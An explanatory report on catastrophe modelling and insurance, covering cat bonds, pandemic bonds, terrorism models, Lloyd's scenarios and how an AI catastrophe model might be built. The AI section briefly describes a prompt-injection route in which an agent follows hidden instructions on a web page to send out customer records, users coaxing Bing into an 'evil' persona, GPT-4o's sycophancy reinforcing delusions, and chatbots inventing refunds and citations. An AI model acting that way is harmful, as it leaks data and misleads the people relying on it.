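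The payout is also weak evidence that AIR had underestimated the risk. Jamaica had bonds in place for the five hurricane seasons from 2021 to 2025. At an annual chance of about 2.35%, the chance of at least one payout in that time was 11%.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

A trigger for a pandemic is harder to design, because the disaster develops over months and the measurements come from the countries it affects. Donors were slow to raise money for the response to the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, so the World Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility to help the poorest countries sooner. The facility had a cash fund, which a committee could spend, and $425 million of insurance from investors.

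World Bank (2017) describes two classes of three-year bonds. Class A raised $225 million, covered influenza and coronaviruses, and paid 6.5% above Libor, the benchmark interest rate of the time. Class B raised $95 million, paid 11.1% above Libor, and covered coronaviruses, Ebola and related viruses, and three other diseases. The Bank bought the other $105 million of cover through swaps, contracts that moved the same risks to other investors. Investors offered to buy far more than the Bank was selling. AIR was the only modeller and also calculated whether an outbreak met the trigger.

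The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus payout:

- At least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- There were at least 250 cases, and confirmed cases made up more than 20% of the total.
- At least 250 people had died in countries eligible to borrow from the Bank.
- At least two countries had 20 or more deaths each.
- The number of cases in eligible countries was growing exponentially, by AIR's calculation.

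**Ebola in Congo.** In 2017 the World Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, promised that cash would go out "with the first case" of Ebola, according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (2020). By July 2019 an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of Congo had killed about 1,700 people, and the bonds had paid nothing. *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025) explains that 250 deaths would have released $45 million, but only if a second country had at least 20 deaths. Neighbouring Uganda had only a few. The cash fund, which had no such rule, paid $61.4 million for two outbreaks in Congo in 2018 and 2019.

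Under the bonds' terms, the COVID-19 pandemic began on December 31, 2019, so the 12 weeks ended in late March. In early April, AIR found that cases in eligible countries weren't yet growing fast enough for a payout. Investors had disagreed about what AIR would find, according to Gulf Times' *Deadly virus fails to trigger World Bank’s pandemic*, but Class B bonds had already fallen to a few cents on the dollar in March. In its next report, dated April 16, AIR found that the outbreak had met every condition.

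The maximum payout for a coronavirus was less than half of the $425 million, because Class A investors could lose only 16.67% of their money:

| | Principal | Share lost | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A bonds | $225 million | 16.67% | $37.5 million |
| Class B bonds | $95 million | 100% | $95 million |
| Class A swaps | $50 million | 16.67% | $8.3 million |
| Class B swaps | $55 million | 100% | $55 million |
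| Total | $425 million | 46% | $195.8 million |

On April 27 the facility divided the money among 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. According to ProgramBusiness' *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* (2020), the bonds' share was due on May 15, four and a half months after the outbreak began. The countries had received all the money by the end of September.

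Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, called the scheme "a good deal for investors, not for global health". She argued that the Bank had attracted investors by making a payout unlikely, although early action against an outbreak is cheaper and works better. Bangin Brim and Clare Wenham made a similar case in the British Medical Journal, and LSE's *World Bank pandemic financing scheme serves private sector interests* (2019) summarises their findings.

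Mukesh Chawla, the Bank's adviser on pandemic financing, replied that the bonds filled a gap between the first response to an outbreak and large-scale aid, according to Financial Advisor's *Investors Cash In On Ebola Bonds That Haven’t Paid Out*. The Bank later pointed out that the poorest countries had only 0.62% of the world's reported COVID-19 cases when the trigger was met, and that donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums, much less than the facility received.

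The critics' argument about cost is weaker than their argument about timing. Tacheva and colleagues cite an estimate that the insurance cost $39 million a year, including fees, for an expected payout of $20 million. That is about twice the expected payout, a low multiple for a catastrophe bond. Investors as a group did badly. They had earned roughly $72 million above Libor by May 2020, when they lost $132.5 million. But a single pandemic can't show whether the price was fair.

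But delay can make the same payout much less useful. Tacheva and colleagues also cite figures showing that the cost of an effective response to the 2014 Ebola epidemic rose from $5 million in the first month to $71 million three months later and $490 million a month after that. The Bank's 0.62% figure is only a partial answer, because poor countries with few tests would have missed many cases. A country that undercounted deaths could likewise delay its own payout.

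The World Bank shelved plans for a second set of pandemic bonds in 2020. Clarke's *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back* called this a "major step backwards", because poor countries would have less money arranged in advance for the next outbreak. The Centre for Disaster Protection's *The future of pandemic financing* argues that the Bank had never made clear whether it mainly wanted to deliver money quickly and cheaply or to create a new market for pandemic risk. The facility could have created the market even if it overpaid for its cover.

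### Proposals for AI catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers proposes that the developers of the most advanced AI systems sponsor bonds against disasters such as an AI-run cyberattack on a power grid. It assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and a multiple of 4 to 6. It adds the expected loss again on top, so the coupon is:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

By the usual definition, this is a multiple of 5 to 7. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of collateral. AI Frontiers suggests the market could later grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion.

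The 2% expected loss is an assumption, not a model's output, and selling the bonds wouldn't test it very well. A 12% coupon would be six times an expected loss of 2%, but only 2.4 times an expected loss of 5%, which is an ordinary multiple. AI Frontiers argues that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest the risk is higher than developers or regulators assume. But investors might also refuse because the trigger is unclear or because they already own too many technology shares.

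An AI Frontiers article considers three possible payout triggers for an AI catastrophe bond. Court-awarded damages would match the harm well but could take years to establish. A measured trigger, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, would be faster but might not correspond to any harm. The third option, total losses from AI across the industry, would avoid disputes over which company was at fault, but someone would still have to decide which losses AI had caused. The article suggests combining the first two, so that a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court ruling releases it, though victims would still have to wait for the court.

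Jamaica's trigger works partly because the US National Hurricane Center measures every storm and has no stake in the bond. For many AI incidents, the developer would have the best records. Each developer could write its own trigger before selling a bond, and investors could demand a higher coupon if the trigger was vague. Trigger definitions could then change as AI does. But investors and developers would be negotiating over their own costs, and neither would have much reason to make the trigger match the harm to victims.

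An AI developer may know much more than investors about its own systems, whereas Jamaica knows little more than they do about next year's hurricanes. Suppose investors charge every developer 12%, and one developer has found a serious flaw that raises its expected loss to 15%. The bond would be a bargain for that developer but expensive for a safer one, so the riskiest developers would be the keenest to issue bonds.

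The AI Frontiers article proposes to address this with outside audits and a safety index, and developers that score well would pay lower coupons. Audits could reveal some of what developers know, but someone would still have to turn an index score into an annual probability of loss. The incentive might also be small. On $100 million of cover, a coupon of 10% instead of 14% would save a developer $4 million a year, while leading developers already spend hundreds of millions on safety research and compliance, according to the article. Trout and colleagues also doubt that bonds alone could reveal the risk, because someone must assess it, at considerable cost, before a sponsor can issue a bond. They discuss bonds as one of several ways to pay for AI disasters and note that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

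Investors like hurricane bonds partly because a storm in Jamaica has little effect on the stock market. An AI disaster large enough to trigger a bond would probably also push down AI companies' shares, as AI Frontiers acknowledges. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading AI-related companies have produced about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's release. An investor with $90 million in shares and $10 million in an AI bond would lose $28 million if the bond paid out in full and the shares fell by 20%.

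AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by also betting against technology shares. That bet would lose money whenever the shares rose, so investors would probably want a higher coupon to compensate. The bond would then look riskier to anyone inferring a probability from its price, even if the chance of an AI disaster had not changed.

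## Terrorism models and Lloyd's disaster scenarios

Hurricane modellers can use past landfalls to estimate how often hurricanes will strike. Terrorist attacks large enough to threaten an insurer are too rare for this method, and attackers change their plans when defences improve. Modelling firms therefore use expert judgement and game theory to estimate how often such attacks will happen. Lloyd's (the London insurance market) and several regulators instead ask insurers what a specified disaster would cost, whatever its probability.

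### How terrorism models work

The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers more than $30 billion, and AIR, EQECAT and RMS released terrorism models the next year. The event set in these models pairs possible targets, such as office towers and airports, with types of attack, such as truck bombs and anthrax releases. Each pair has a location, a size and an annual frequency. The exposure includes people as well as buildings, because workers' compensation policies cover employees hurt at work.

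For a bomb, the hazard module calculates the pressure of the blast at each nearby building. Engineers use this scaling rule:

Z = R / W^(1/3)

R is the distance from the bomb and W is the weight of explosive. Places with the same Z have about the same peak pressure, so a one-tonne bomb at 50 metres is like an eight-tonne bomb at 100 metres. Doubling the weight moves each pressure level only 26% farther out and enlarges the area inside it by 59%. Modellers can therefore be quite wrong about the size of a bomb and still estimate the damage reasonably well. The rule doesn't account for how streets and tall buildings redirect a blast, but engineers can check their calculations against weapons tests and real bombings, such as Oklahoma City in 1995.

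For anthrax or a toxic gas, a dispersion model simulates how the wind spreads the cloud and estimates how much each person breathes in. The result depends on the weather, the quality of the material and the ventilation of each building. Modellers have few real attacks to check the model against, so their damage estimates are much less reliable for these weapons than for bombs.

The frequency of attacks is harder to estimate than the damage. AIR relied on a panel that included former intelligence officials. RMS used game theory, on the assumption that attackers weigh the damage they could do against their chance of success. Suppose that attackers choose between a tower and a shopping centre in proportion to the damage they can expect to cause:

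| Target | Loss if the attack succeeds | Chance of success | Expected loss per attempt | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower | $1,000 million | 20% | $200 million | 50% |
| Shopping centre | $400 million | 50% | $200 million | 50% |

The tower's owner then hires guards, who halve the chance that an attempt there succeeds. The tower's expected loss per attempt falls to $100 million, and two-thirds of attempts now target the shopping centre. If attackers make one attempt every ten years, the shopping centre's expected loss rises from $10 million a year to $13.3 million, even though the building has not changed.

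This calculation gives each target's share of the attacks, but the modeller still has to supply the total number, and estimates of it can vary widely. Suppose experts agree that a certain bomb would cost an insurer $100 million to $300 million, but their estimates of its frequency range from once in 50 years to once in 5,000. The expected loss is then between $20,000 and $6 million a year. Most of that range comes from the frequency estimates, which differ by a factor of 100, while the damage estimates differ by a factor of three.

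### Reviews by RAND and the National Research Council

Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, used RMS's model without relying on any one estimate of how often attacks would happen. In *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005), Willis, Morral and colleagues compared the risk in American cities to help the government divide up its security grants. They ran the model under three views of the terrorist threat, because nobody could show which was correct. Dixon, Lempert and colleagues went further in *The Federal Role in Terrorism Insurance* (2007). They took the losses from RMS's model, treated the likelihood of an attack as unknown, and looked for policies that would work well under a wide range of assumptions.

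The US National Research Council, which advised the government on science, was more critical of the Department of Homeland Security's models. In 2008 it advised the department not to base decisions on its bioterrorism assessment in its existing form. One objection was that the assessment gave fixed probabilities to terrorists' choices, as if they were chance events, when attackers look for weak points. In a wider review in 2010, the Council found the department's methods adequate for natural disasters but not for terrorism, because nobody had tested whether they were valid for terrorism.

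The 2010 review also criticised a common formula that multiplies the chance of an attempt, the chance that it succeeds and the damage it would do. As in the tower example, better security can change where attackers strike, so an analyst can't estimate the chance of an attempt without knowing the other two numbers.

The Council was not reviewing insurers' models, and RMS's use of game theory partly addresses the Council's objection to fixed probabilities. But insurers' models also depend on judgements about attackers that nobody can test against a long record.

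### Limits around one site, and government backstops

Many insurers manage terrorism risk by limiting how much they could lose at any one place. Suppose an insurer is willing to lose $200 million to a truck bomb outside a railway station. It covers ten buildings nearby, each worth $30 million. The bomb would destroy the four closest, a loss of $120 million, and the other six would lose a quarter of their value, or $45 million. The total loss would be $165 million, so the insurer can cover one more building worth up to $35 million in the area the bomb would destroy.

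An underwriter can apply this rule without estimating how often bombs go off. The rating agency A.M. Best also asks insurers how much a large truck bomb could cost them. But the limit doesn't help an insurer decide what premium to charge. An insurer close to its limit at ten sites could also lose far more than $200 million if attackers strike several at once, as they did in 2001.

After those attacks, reinsurers withdrew much of their terrorism cover. Trout and colleagues write that the collapse of this market froze construction and grounded aircraft. In 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses. If an attack costs the industry more than $200 million, the government pays 80% of each insurer's losses above a deductible, up to a total of $100 billion a year. The deductible is 20% of the insurer's premiums from the previous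 year in the types of insurance the law covers.

Suppose an insurer collects $1 billion in such premiums and an attack leads to $700 million in claims. The insurer pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million, and the government pays the other $400 million. The programme expires at the end of 2027. A Senate committee approved its renewal in September 2026.

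British insurers set up a shared reinsurer, Pool Re, in 1993 after bombings in London. Its members pay the first part of any loss. According to Pool Re (2026), it then has these resources:

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pool Re's investment fund | £7.4 billion |
| Reinsurance that Pool Re has bought | £2.75 billion |
| A security sold to investors | £0.10 billion |
| Past premiums held by the government | about £2.4 billion |

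These add up to £12.65 billion. Pool Re reports a total of £13.1 billion, which presumably includes the members' own share. The government guarantees anything beyond that and has never had to pay.

Both schemes make an insurer's largest possible loss easier to calculate, so insurers can sell terrorism cover without a reliable estimate of how often attacks happen. Taxpayers take on much of the remaining uncertainty.

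### Lloyd's realistic disaster scenarios

Lloyd's is a market of syndicates, groups of investors who put up capital to sell insurance. The Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea exploded in 1988, and Hurricane Andrew and the Northridge earthquake followed within six years. Each disaster brought claims on many policies across the market at once. Verisk's *Why Lloyd's Underwriters Need to Consider Casualty Disaster Scenarios* reports that Lloyd's responded in the mid-1990s by introducing "realistic disaster scenarios", descriptions of imaginary disasters for which each syndicate must estimate its losses.

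Lloyd's *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)* requires every syndicate to report its estimated losses from a compulsory list of scenarios. For 2026 the list includes a Florida windstorm, earthquakes in California and Japan, a UK flood, terrorism and cyber risks. Each syndicate must also invent two scenarios that could cause it large losses and that the listed ones don't cover. Syndicates must report on more specialised scenarios, such as a collision between aircraft, only if the estimated loss passes a threshold.

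A scenario specifies what happens, where it happens and which assumptions syndicates should use, so that Lloyd's can add up their loss estimates. Early estimates were hard to compare. In 2004 Lloyd's overhauled the scenarios to make syndicates' reports more consistent and to better estimate the whole market's exposure, according to its *April 2004 Realistic Disaster Scenarios* (2004).

The syndicate reports a gross loss, the total it would owe on all the affected policies, and a net loss, what remains after its reinsurers pay.

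In one compulsory scenario, two windstorms strike the US Atlantic coast in succession. Suppose a syndicate's reinsurance pays the part of each storm's loss above £20 million, up to £100 million in total. The first storm costs the syndicate £90 million, and the reinsurance pays £70 million. The second costs £60 million, but only £30 million of cover is left. The syndicate bears £50 million in total. If it had considered each storm separately, it would have expected to bear only £40 million.

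Lloyd's uses the results to limit how much business a syndicate can take on. Under its 2026 rules, a syndicate's gross loss from a scenario should not exceed 80% of the sum of its required economic capital and forecast profit, and its final net loss should not exceed 30% of that sum. For a syndicate with £200 million of required capital and a forecast profit of £20 million, the limits are £176 million gross and £66 million net.

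Suppose the California earthquake would cost this syndicate £150 million, and its reinsurance covers losses between £30 million and £100 million. Its net loss would be £80 million, which is too high. Raising the upper end of the reinsurance to £120 million would reduce the net loss to £60 million. But if the gross loss were £190 million, the syndicate would have to insure less property in California to meet the gross limit, because reinsurance doesn't reduce the gross loss. The gross limit also protects Lloyd's if reinsurers fail to pay.

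These limits apply to the two scenarios that syndicates invent if they use Lloyd's standard model, because Lloyd's thinks those scenarios better capture the particular risks of their business. Syndicates with their own capital models are exempt from the limits for these two scenarios. From the 2027 planning round, Lloyd's also requires a written description of both invented scenarios.

### What scenarios add, and what they miss

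An insurer can use a scenario to find accumulation that its catastrophe model leaves out, because a scenario needs a description of events but no long record of them. In January 2026 Lloyd's was developing scenarios for a limited war in the South China Sea and a "doom loop" in credit markets, according to the trade association for Lloyd's underwriters (LMA 2026). A syndicate can count the ships and factories it covers near such a war, even though nobody could estimate the war's frequency from past claims.

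However, an insurer can't use a scenario to set a premium without knowing the scenario's probability. Lloyd's also can't be sure that its limits are equally strict for all syndicates. A Florida windstorm might give one syndicate close to its worst possible year, while another does most of its business in places that no scenario affects. Syndicates could also stay within the limits by selling more cover just outside the area of an imaginary disaster.

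Scenarios aren't fully independent of catastrophe models either. In 2004 RMS issued tools to help syndicates calculate their scenario losses with its software. According to Insurance Journal, the 24 firms that licensed this software managed 80% of the market's capacity, so errors in it could have affected many syndicates' results.

Past disasters have led Lloyd's to revise its scenarios. It raised the upper limits of its Florida, Gulf of Mexico and US windstorm scenarios for the start of 2006, according to Insurance Post's *Lloyd's raises upper disaster limit*. Hurricane Katrina had struck a few months earlier, so Lloyd's had probably decided that the old scenarios were too mild.

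The Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion in 2010 exposed a different weakness, which was that the same syndicates could have to pay several companies for one event. i-law lists five companies involved in the disaster, including Transocean and Halliburton, whose insurance had ended up at least partly at Lloyd's. Piper Alpha had already shown that one explosion at sea could cause claims on many policies, but Lloyd's noticed this version of the problem only after Deepwater Horizon. It then asked marine underwriters for new scenarios.

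The compulsory list for 2026 includes a Gulf of Mexico windstorm and a Japanese earthquake, so it covers disasters similar to Katrina and Tohoku. It has no Thai flood, New Zealand earthquake, California wildfire or pandemic, although all have caused large insured losses since 2011. Lloyd's chooses events that would affect most of the market. Syndicates can add others, but only if they recognise the danger. To test the loss estimates as well as the list, Lloyd's would need to compare syndicates' estimates for a scenario with their claims from a similar real disaster.

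### The Bank of England's 2026 stress test

Regulators use scenarios to test whole insurance companies. The Bank of England also expects insurers to run "reverse" stress tests, in which they assume they have failed and work out what could have caused it. This can lead managers to consider disasters that aren't on any list of scenarios, but they still have to think of the causes themselves.

In May 2026 the Bank of England ran its first "dynamic" test of general insurers, which sell property, liability and other non-life insurance. The Bank revealed a series of imaginary crises over three weeks. *UK Insurers Urge Bank of England to Rethink 'Dynamic' Stress Test* (Seers and Tinson, 2026) lists an earthquake on the US West Coast, a hurricane in the Gulf of Mexico, a British windstorm, European floods and a cyber event. The test also included a fall in financial markets.

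Insurers could use catastrophe models to estimate some of the losses. Verisk's *DyGIST 2026* matched the imaginary disasters to storms and earthquakes in its own event sets, and gave the amount that demand surge would add to the industry's losses:

| Imaginary disaster | Matching simulated events | Added by demand surge |
|---|---|---|
| UK windstorm Nevis | 2 | 7.0% or 8.4% |
| Hurricane Taurus | 2 | 28.5% or 32.3% |
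| Pacific Northwest earthquake | 1 | 36.1% |

An insurer with $100 million of losses from Taurus before demand surge would report $128.5 million or $132.3 million, depending on which of the two simulated hurricanes it used. It would take the loss from one row of the event loss table and ignore that event's frequency.

The Bank published its results in November. According to Business Quarter's *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies* (2026), the 25 participants represented more than 80% of the market, and none fell below its capital requirement. The fall in financial markets did the most harm, cutting the insurers' combined capital from 183% of the requirement to 158%.

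Reinsurance reduced the insurers' gross losses by about 72%, so they would have paid £28 million of a £100 million loss themselves. If reinsurers had left a tenth of what they owed unpaid, the insurers would have paid £35.2 million, or 26% more. No single reinsurer was responsible for more than 10% of the gross losses from any event, which makes such a shortfall less likely. But some insurers shared reinsurance with other companies in their group or expected the group to give them more capital. The Bank did not test whether those groups could afford to help after the same disasters.

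Insurers complained that so many crises in three weeks were very unlikely. If two disasters each have a 1% annual chance, are independent and can strike at any time of year, the chance that both strike in a given three-week period is only about one in three million. But the Bank mainly wanted to see how insurers manage a crisis, and LMA (2026) describes the exercise as a "fire drill". The objection would be strong if the Bank had used the test to set capital requirements. The pressure was partly artificial. KPMG's *PRA Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test* (2026) points out that in a real crisis insurers would have had market data and messages from trade bodies. The Bank has no plans for another such test before 2029.

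The insurers' estimates for the cyber event, a ransomware attack on manufacturers, varied considerably. The insurers had less claims history and less developed models for cyber attacks than for natural disasters, so they relied heavily on underwriters' judgement. Several also had trouble finding out which technology companies and suppliers their customers depended on, much as insurers had struggled to identify factories' suppliers before the Thailand floods.

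## How an AI catastrophe model could be built

An AI catastrophe model would need the same parts as a hurricane model, from the event set to the financial module. Some of these parts exist. Cyber insurers have modelled outages at cloud companies for years, and CyberCube, which sells cyber risk models, published a classification of AI incidents in September 2026. But in July 2026 Trout and colleagues were still urging modelling firms to start work on formal AI catastrophe scenarios.

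### Listing the events

CyberCube's classification has six "event families". Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, in *Machine State of Mind*, illustrate each one with real incidents:

| Event family | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information | Building or using the AI breaks the law | Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books |
| Output generation failure | The AI gives a person bad information | Deloitte Australia partly refunded a A$440,000 report with invented citations |
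| Automated decision failure | The AI itself makes a bad decision | Air Canada had to honour a refund that its chatbot had invented |
| AI physical perils | A bad decision injures someone or damages property | A jury awarded $243 million over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot |
| Adversarial exploitation | Criminals use AI, or trick it | An employee of the engineering firm Arup sent fraudsters about $25.6 million after a deepfake video call |
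| Supply chain and dependency failure | A model, or something it depends on, fails or becomes unavailable | Claude Fable 5 was on sale for three days in June 2026, then unavailable for weeks |

A modeller could use this list to check for kinds of loss they have missed, but it isn't an event set, which needs entries such as "Provider A's main model is unavailable for eight hours", each with an annual frequency. Laux and colleagues give no frequencies or estimates of future losses.

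The families also mix catastrophes with single claims. The deepfake call cost one company money, while the withdrawal of a model can affect every company that uses it. To find the events that matter for accumulation, a modeller needs to know how one cause reaches many policyholders. Trout and colleagues distinguish three ways:

- **Single point of failure.** Many firms depend on one company or product, and it fails.
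- **Correlation.** Firms with different suppliers suffer from the same outside cause, such as a court ruling that makes all of them liable, or a flaw in a protocol that nearly all AI agents use.
- **Systemic risk.** The loss comes from AI agents interacting with each other, as when trading programs react to one another and cause a sudden market crash.

Single points of failure are the easiest to simulate. The modeller can list the main providers and model what happens if they fail, individually or in combination. For the second group, the modeller can at least list possible causes and work out which firms each would affect.

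Systemic failures are much harder, because nobody designs them and they may not resemble anything on a list. In 2023, users coaxed Microsoft's Bing chatbot into playing an "evil" character and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts when it searched the web, which made the character easier to bring out. Trout and colleagues expect that at most fifty people in the world study such failures full-time.

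A catastrophe model is also supposed to describe the coming year, and AI may change a lot in that time. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, the agents covered by a one-year policy will be able to handle tasks about eight times as long at the end of the policy as at the start.

### What could stand in for wind speed

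Hurricane modellers can put any two storms on one scale, but *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang et al., 2026) argues that the failure of an AI provider has "no obvious severity scale". The same provider can have an outage, a security flaw or an update that causes wrong answers to certain questions, and each harms its customers in a different way.

For an outage, duration is a reasonable substitute because anyone can measure it and a longer outage usually costs more. The share of deployments affected could correspond to a storm's size. Each large provider runs several families of models, so a fault in one may leave the others working.

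Duration is a poor measure of failures in which the model keeps running. Trout and colleagues point out that a faulty agent often appears to work normally while it produces plausible but wrong results, so its owner may not know when the fault began. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, and reversed the update a week later because the model had become sycophantic and could reinforce users' delusions. A modeller could easily record that the fault lasted a week, but would learn little from that about the harm.

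The cost of a wrong answer also depends on what the AI has permission to do. Suppose an update raises an agent's error rate from 0.1% to 1%, the agent handles 10,000 requests a day, and nobody notices for five days. The update causes 450 extra errors. If the agent can only approve refunds averaging $50, those errors cost $22,500. If it can approve payments averaging $5,000, they cost $2.25 million.

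One way to grade permissions is to count how many of three risky things an agent can do: read material from untrusted sources, see private data, and send information out or make important changes. An agent with all three could read a malicious web page and follow hidden instructions to send out a customer's records. Some security experts therefore advise allowing an agent at most two. This scale would be crude, since nobody has shown how much greater the losses are with three permissions than with two. Permissions are also a feature of the firm rather than the fault, much as a weak roof is a feature of the house, so a modeller could reasonably record them with the exposure data instead.

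### Finding out who depends on what

Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google provide the underlying models for over 80% of AI deployments. The cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply roughly 60% of the computing, storage and networking that AI agents run on. A failure at any of these companies could therefore affect a large share of an insurer's customers.

These market shares don't measure an insurer's exposure. Elsewhere Trout and colleagues describe the 80% as a share of what businesses buy through providers' programming interfaces, which would leave out firms that run free models on their own computers. One insurer's customers could also depend on a single provider much more than the market does. To find its exposure, the insurer would need to map which models each customer uses, which cloud they run on, and which outside tools and data they need. Trout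 and colleagues write that nobody systematically tracks this information for AI agents.

Cyber insurers already scan customers' systems from the outside to see what technology they use. Laux and colleagues explain that such a scan can show that a company uses Claude, but can't easily show whether the company uses it to, say, summarise meetings or approve loans. The scan also can't show how widely staff use Claude, which other systems it can reach, or whether the company has dismissed the people who once did the work, which would make an outage harder to get through.

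The dependency may also be indirect. CyberCube divides the AI supply chain into eight layers, from the machines that make chips to the applications that companies buy. A law firm may know which research tool it uses, but not which model the tool relies on or where that model runs.

Insurers can send questionnaires, but the answers soon go out of date and may be wrong to begin with. In one survey, nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Trout and colleagues see a significant disconnect between these findings, but the evidence for it is fairly weak, because the surveys covered different groups and a firm can manage its risks adequately without having a mature system.

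Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers get usage data from model providers, as car insurers get driving data from a device in the car. A provider could report how many requests a customer makes, which model version it uses, which tools its agents call, and whether it has switched off the content filters. This would be far better than a yearly questionnaire, but the customer would have to consent, and each provider would see only the use of its own models.

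### The effect of a shared provider

Suppose an insurer covers 400 firms, and each has a 1% chance per year of an AI failure that costs $300,000. The average annual loss is 400 × 1% × $300,000, or $1.2 million. If the failures are independent, the insurer will usually have about four claims a year, and the 1-in-200-year loss is ten claims, or $3 million.

Now suppose that the losses come only from an outage at one provider. The outage has a 2% chance of happening each year and would hit 200 of the firms at once, at a total cost of $60 million. The average annual loss is still 2% × $60 million, or $1.2 million, but the 1-in-200-year loss is now $60 million. The insurer could not tell the two cases apart by their average losses, and in the second case it would see no claims in most years.

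Spreading the customers over more providers helps only if the providers fail separately:

| Cause of the losses | Average annual loss | 1-in-200-year loss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures at 400 firms | $1.2 million | $3 million |
| One provider, with a 2% chance of an outage that hits 200 firms | $1.2 million | $60 million |
| Two independent providers, each with a 2% chance of an outage that hits 100 firms | $1.2 million | $30 million |
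| The same two providers, but half of each one's outages start at a cloud company they share | $1.2 million | $60 million |

In the last row, the shared cloud company has a 1% chance per year of taking down both providers, which brings the 1-in-200-year loss back to $60 million. An insurer that mapped the model providers but not the cloud company they share would have underestimated this loss by half.

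The result also depends heavily on how often the outage happens. If the single provider's outage had a 0.4% annual chance instead of 2%, it would no longer be part of the 1-in-200-year loss.

Leung and colleagues argue that a premium high enough to cover the largest correlated loss would be more than any customer would pay. Judging by the example, this claim seems too strong for a limited outage. Suppose the insurer holds enough capital to cover the 1-in-200-year loss, and its investors want 5% a year on the part above the average loss. Ignoring expenses, each firm would pay about $3,200 if the failures were independent and about $10,400 if they all came from the single provider. The higher premium is expensive, but at about three and a half times the expected loss, it is within the usual range for catastrophe bonds.

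Their argument is more convincing for failures with no clear upper limit. Bolivar writes in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* that a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses across many industries and countries at once, leaving reinsurers with fewer unaffected premiums to draw on than after a hurricane.

### Estimating the damage to each firm

The vulnerability module would need curves that relate the length of an outage to the income a firm loses. In an eight-hour outage, a company that uses AI to draft advertisements might lose nothing, while one whose AI agents answer every customer call might lose most of a day's sales. Modellers could estimate some of these curves by experiment, much as engineers test roofs in wind tunnels. Software engineers already practise "chaos testing", in which they deliberately break part of a system to see how the rest responds.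 A firm could learn something about its own curve by switching off its AI for an hour.

Backups can lower the loss. Trout and colleagues write that most developers of AI applications keep a second provider ready to take over. If 150 of the 200 firms in the example could switch without loss, the outage would cost $15 million instead of $60 million.

But the backup may fail at the same time. Research by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen found that apparently separate AI systems often share infrastructure, data and ways of making decisions, according to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026). The backup could also become overloaded if thousands of firms switched to it in the same hour. Because the value of a backup depends on which event has happened, a modeller can't give each firm that has one a fixed discount.

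Trout and colleagues propose using test results in place of claims data for failures in which an AI gives wrong answers or takes wrong actions. Performance evaluations, which run the AI system on realistic tasks, would show how often it fails. Red teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave, would show how bad a failure could be. Trout and colleagues would calculate the premium by multiplying frequency, severity and usage, then adjusting for the system's design, the industry and accumulation. Tests measure the current system, which may have changed since the claims data were collected.

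The tests are much less useful for predicting whether many firms will fail together. Suppose 100 banks use the same model, and it gets 1% of loan decisions wrong at each of them. If the errors are scattered at random, each bank has small, steady losses. If they all come from misreading a new tax form, every bank could have a year's worth of errors in the same week. The model would score 99% in both cases. Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* reports that the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re considers this a weakness of current evaluations, because their standard tests aren't designed to capture correlated failures. Gallagher Re also warns that insurers can't price a model's risk properly if its developer keeps it from independent testers, and that they may charge more because of the uncertainty.

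A modeller would also need to know how much each safeguard reduces losses. Cyber insurance offers some evidence, but it is hard to interpret. Trout and colleagues show that the best-performing quarter of large US cyber insurers paid out a much smaller share of their premiums in claims than the market average, and attribute this partly to insurers choosing customers carefully and requiring safeguards. But they ranked the insurers by this same measure, so luck alone would produce some of the gap. They also cite a German survey in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years at insured firms and by about 250% across the economy. Insurance may have made the insured firms safer, but it's also possible that safer firms were more likely to buy it.

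Modeling lawsuits requires a different kind of vulnerability function, which estimates who will pay and how much. Verisk has developed one for disputes such as those over opioids. It simulates court verdicts, picks the liable companies and divides the damages among them according to their size, their industry's revenue and the results of past litigation. It assumes that plaintiffs tend to sue larger companies and that those companies pay a larger share.

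Suppose a court awards $300 million against three companies with revenues of $6 billion, $3 billion and $1 billion. If the damages were divided in proportion to revenue, the companies would owe $180 million, $90 million and $30 million. An insurer that covered the second company up to $50 million would pay the full amount of its coverage.

Verisk says such liability models are at an early stage compared with property models. To adapt one to AI, a modeller would have to estimate how courts will divide damages between the company that developed an AI system and the company that used it. There are few verdicts to learn from, and the two companies' contract may shift the cost from one to the other whatever the court decides.

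### Working out what the policies pay

The financial module is the most certain part of a hurricane model, but for AI it could be one of the least certain. Many policies neither name AI nor exclude it, which is known as silent cover. Trout and colleagues report that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent in March 2026.

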